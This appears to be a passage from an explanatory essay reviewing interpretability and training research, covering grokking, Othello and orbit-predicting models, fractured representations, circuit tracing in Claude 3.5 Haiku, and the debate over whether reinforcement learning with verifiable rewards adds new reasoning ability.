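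This reply may well be correct, but it makes the targeting version less interesting. That version seemed to set a boundary on the growth in capability, between exams and formal proofs on one side and ordinary work on the other. If developers can also target animation, architecture and data analysis, with human judges deciding what counts as good, that boundary has moved a long way in a year. The remaining claim is that each kind of work needs its own training. Testing it requires a record of which types of project a developer trained for, and no leading developer has published one.

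The view has a better case on tasks that give less guidance about what a good result would be. A freelance project comes with a clear brief and a professional's version for comparison, and the index leaves out jobs that require going back and forth with the client. Research provides less guidance. For the research papers that expert reviewers rejected and the evaluations that METR's staff found useless, the agent had to decide what was worth doing as well as do it. Alpöge made many of those decisions for the Riemann proof, and mathematicians had settled what was worth doing for the other two problems decades earlier, by agreeing that the questions were important.

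## What training builds inside a model

Training may leave a model with a few general methods or an enormous store of shortcuts. A complete record of what the developer trained the model to do would not show which, and its test answers may not either, so researchers have to examine the network itself.

When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out what information these contain, researchers use a *probe*, a small separate program trained to predict some fact from the activations alone, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also delete or overwrite the relevant activations and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used the information.

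### How a small network learned to add on a clock

The clearest case of a general method comes from arithmetic modulo a prime, where counting starts again at 0 after the last number, as on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of such calculations. They replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 got that half almost perfectly right within 1,000 steps. It showed hardly any success on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to master it. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking". On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, however, networks only memorised their examples in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

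In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network had learned to add numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. Modulo 7, for example, each unit would be a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4°. To add 5 and 4, you turn by five units and then by four more. Those nine units make one full circle plus two units, which is the position of 2.

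The network does this with sines and cosines. If w is the angle for one unit, it represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and combines two numbers with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One circle separates the correct answer from its neighbours rather poorly, so the network adds up the scores from several circles with different angles. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, two circles would give:

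| Possible answer | Score with 51.4° per unit | Score with 102.9° per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With 113 numbers, the neighbours would score 0.998 on the slowest circle, so the extra circles matter much more. The network used five circles. The loss rose considerably when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of them from the network's output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

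They could also follow the method as it formed. The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation method gradually took shape, although performance on new sums hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded, so the jump came from a mechanism that had been building up steadily.

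Here optimisation first produced a store of answers and then, from the same examples, a general rule. The rule replaced the stored answers largely because of *weight decay*, which continually shrinks the weights during training. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favoured it. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar, though the run on division modulo 97 generalised without weight decay.

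The task was ideal for finding a rule because one exact rule covers every case and the network was tiny, but the analysis still took a lot of manual work. Networks can also find different rules for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an account of how the circular representation arises from random starting weights.

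### The board inside the Othello model

The board game Othello is a harder case. Players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps a line of enemy pieces between two of their own, the trapped pieces change to that player's colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a language model only on lists of moves. The lists didn't include the rules or show the board, yet over 99% of the moves the model predicted were legal.

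The researchers found that a probe could accurately read the state of the board from the model's activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. At first only a fairly complex probe worked, which left some doubt about whether the probe itself was doing the calculation. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed much of that doubt by showing that a very simple probe works well if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", because the model represents each piece relative to the player whose turn it is.

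Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

In 2024, however, researchers examined how the original model works out the board and concluded that it uses a "bag of heuristics". *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of these rules. If someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The model has many rules that each cover a few squares, instead of the single rule about captured lines that a person would learn and apply anywhere on the board.

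These two findings are compatible. The model keeps an internal board and uses it to choose moves, but it updates the board with a patchwork of local rules. The patchwork is much more general than a list of games, since each rule applies in a vast number of positions. Some of the duplication may come from the design of the network, which has no simple way of running one routine on each square in turn. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) is consistent with this picture. It searches for individual neurons that follow such rules, and also describes the model as updating a board and then using it to predict moves.

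In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello models could use their internal representation of the board for anything besides predicting the next move. They trained the models a little further on small sets of positions with arbitrary labels, always giving identical boards the same label. A model that relied on the board should then treat identical boards alike and different boards differently. The models did this poorly. They tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same legal moves, as if they had learned only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

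But another of their results is more favourable. They trained models to judge from a list of moves which colour had more pieces on the board. A transformer, the usual design for language models, was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict Othello moves, and 75.4% if it had started from random weights. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught the transformer something about the board that also helped with this second task.

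### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment was about planets. In the seventeenth century, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also governs falling apples and tides. The force of gravity between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and decreases with the square of the distance between them.

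Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formulas were nonsense, and each sample of solar systems produced a different one. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time from the same kind of data.

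A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. To allow for this, the researchers included two correct forces from each test orbit among the training examples. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the result was no better.

They gave a smaller version of the test to three commercial models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of an unnamed quantity, which was the force, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. These models could all have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to apply what they had learned. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well behind the leading ones.

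The most informative reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the failure to how the original model received positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words. The model learned only roughly which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it could not have calculated the force.

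When Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training, a model that could see 100 earlier positions learned the geometry of ellipses. Probes could read the length and width of the orbit from its activations almost perfectly. They then let the model see only the last two positions. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²,

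so a model with only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. Probes now recovered the force almost perfectly, and the ellipse less well.

The same kind of network therefore learned Kepler's method or Newton's, depending on how many past positions it was given. Kepler's method gave better long-range predictions because it averages out errors over many positions. It is also a general method for orbits, though it doesn't apply to falling objects, and a researcher who looks only for Newton's laws could mistake it for a set of unrelated shortcuts. However, Liu and colleagues already knew the right answer when they chose to give the model two positions, and they used probes instead of repeating Vafa and colleagues' test on new tasks. They showed that training can produce the Newtonian representation, but not that a model would find it without such help or apply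 it to new tasks.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues make the strongest case that good performance can hide bad structure. They compare two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one picture shows everything the network can do.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Its neurons reflect the design of a skull. The skull's left and right sides share most of their machinery, and changing a single weight may open the mouth or make the skull wink. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network to copy the skull picture in the usual way, by reducing its error step by step. Its picture looks identical, but its neurons show irregular patches, and changing almost any weight distorts the skull in a meaningless way.

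Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do the same job, and entangled because jobs that should be independent interfere with each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, for instance, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Its training may have unified the two kinds of counting or only hidden that they were still separate, and the researchers admit that they can't tell which from its answers.

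The comparison with language models is far from proof. A network that has to draw one skull gains nothing from understanding skulls in general, whereas a language model has to handle counting in millions of contexts. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that a network trained on trillions of skulls might discover symmetry. The experiment also contrasts two kinds of selection, because Picbreeder's visitors selected networks too, but without a fixed target. So the skulls are evidence against one common way of optimising, not against the idea that optimisation can produce good structure.

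The newest follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. Sheppard and colleagues trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and rewarded the first when its activations were easy to compress, which encourages regular patterns. The networks that drew pictures became visibly more orderly. On division modulo 97, the typical network generalised in about a twelfth of the steps required with weight decay alone. Optimising for good structure therefore produced more of it in these networks, but the researchers have not yet shown that the method works in large language models.

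### Intermediate steps in a production model

All of these networks were built for research. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released the year before. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found activity that represented Texas as an intermediate step, which the model would not have needed if it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced this activity with the corresponding activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model was therefore combining two facts, at least partly, and the step from state to capital also worked for a different state.

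Their study also included a case that Kumar and colleagues cite as evidence of fracture. To add 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated that the sum was around 92, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. Together these point to 95, without carrying the one as children learn to do. This method is less tidy than the rotation method and may break down on longer numbers. But the model still calculates the answer rather than retrieving a stored one, and people who are good at mental arithmetic also combine an estimate with a last digit.

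The researchers report that their tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A model that works out one capital city in two steps may use shortcuts for many other questions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also reaches a mixed conclusion, arguing that deep learning systems often fall short of scientific understanding, which organises many phenomena under a few reusable principles. It cites the observation that language models use "parallel, heterogeneous mechanisms" for different tasks.

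### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks has driven much recent progress, and it might seem the strongest case for mere optimisation. One theory is that it only makes models more likely to produce answers they could already reach. To test this, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. Even a small chance of success on each try can become a large chance of at least one success over many tries.

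Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Afterwards, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | One try | Ten tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.5% | 37% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single try, but the original model can solve more of the test with enough tries.

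Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed one try at each, but the originals solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of science and maths problems, the original version of a model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more than the trained version when both had 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the one-try success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share solved within 256 tries.

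Because a model given so many tries might guess the right number, Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest maths problems. In one set, the original model had solved 25 of these problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a solution has to pass every test. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, did let a model solve problems that had been out of its reach. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would do the same.

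Other researchers soon argued that it does. As *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reports, Mingjie Liu and colleagues maintained that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the original even with many tries. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains how both results are possible. It followed individual problems through training. The model began to solve some problems that it had previously failed in 256 tries, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. When training used only problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts, the trained model solved more problems within 256 tries than the original did. The losses came from continuing to train on problems the model could already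 solve. A fall in the total number of problems solved is therefore poor evidence that the model learned nothing new.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) continues the sceptical case, arguing that ordinary reinforcement learning, without an outside source of solutions, can only strengthen, preserve or lose what the original model already produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts part of this reasoning, agreeing that a problem with no correct attempts earns no reward and so offers nothing to reinforce. But it argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this obstacle. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rough consensus that the outcome depends on the starting point, and that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities a model already has but may unlock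 new ones near the edge of what it can do.

The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in a trivial sense the original model already contains every proof, but it matters how likely the model is to produce one. For example, if training raises the chance of getting each step of a 200-step task right from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing the task rises from less than one in a billion to about 13%, though no single step is new. Even with 256 tries, the original model would have only about one chance in five million of succeeding. Yue and colleagues tested problems that a model answers in one stretch of reasoning, where this effect is much smaller than in work that takes an agent hours or days.

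The sharpening theory would also support the artefact view less than it first appears to. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model already had, those abilities must have come from earlier training, which for the models in the maths experiments was mostly text prediction. The ability to solve hard problems would then have come largely from an objective that never scored solutions, and the verifiable rewards, which look most like training to the test, would only have made the models more reliable.
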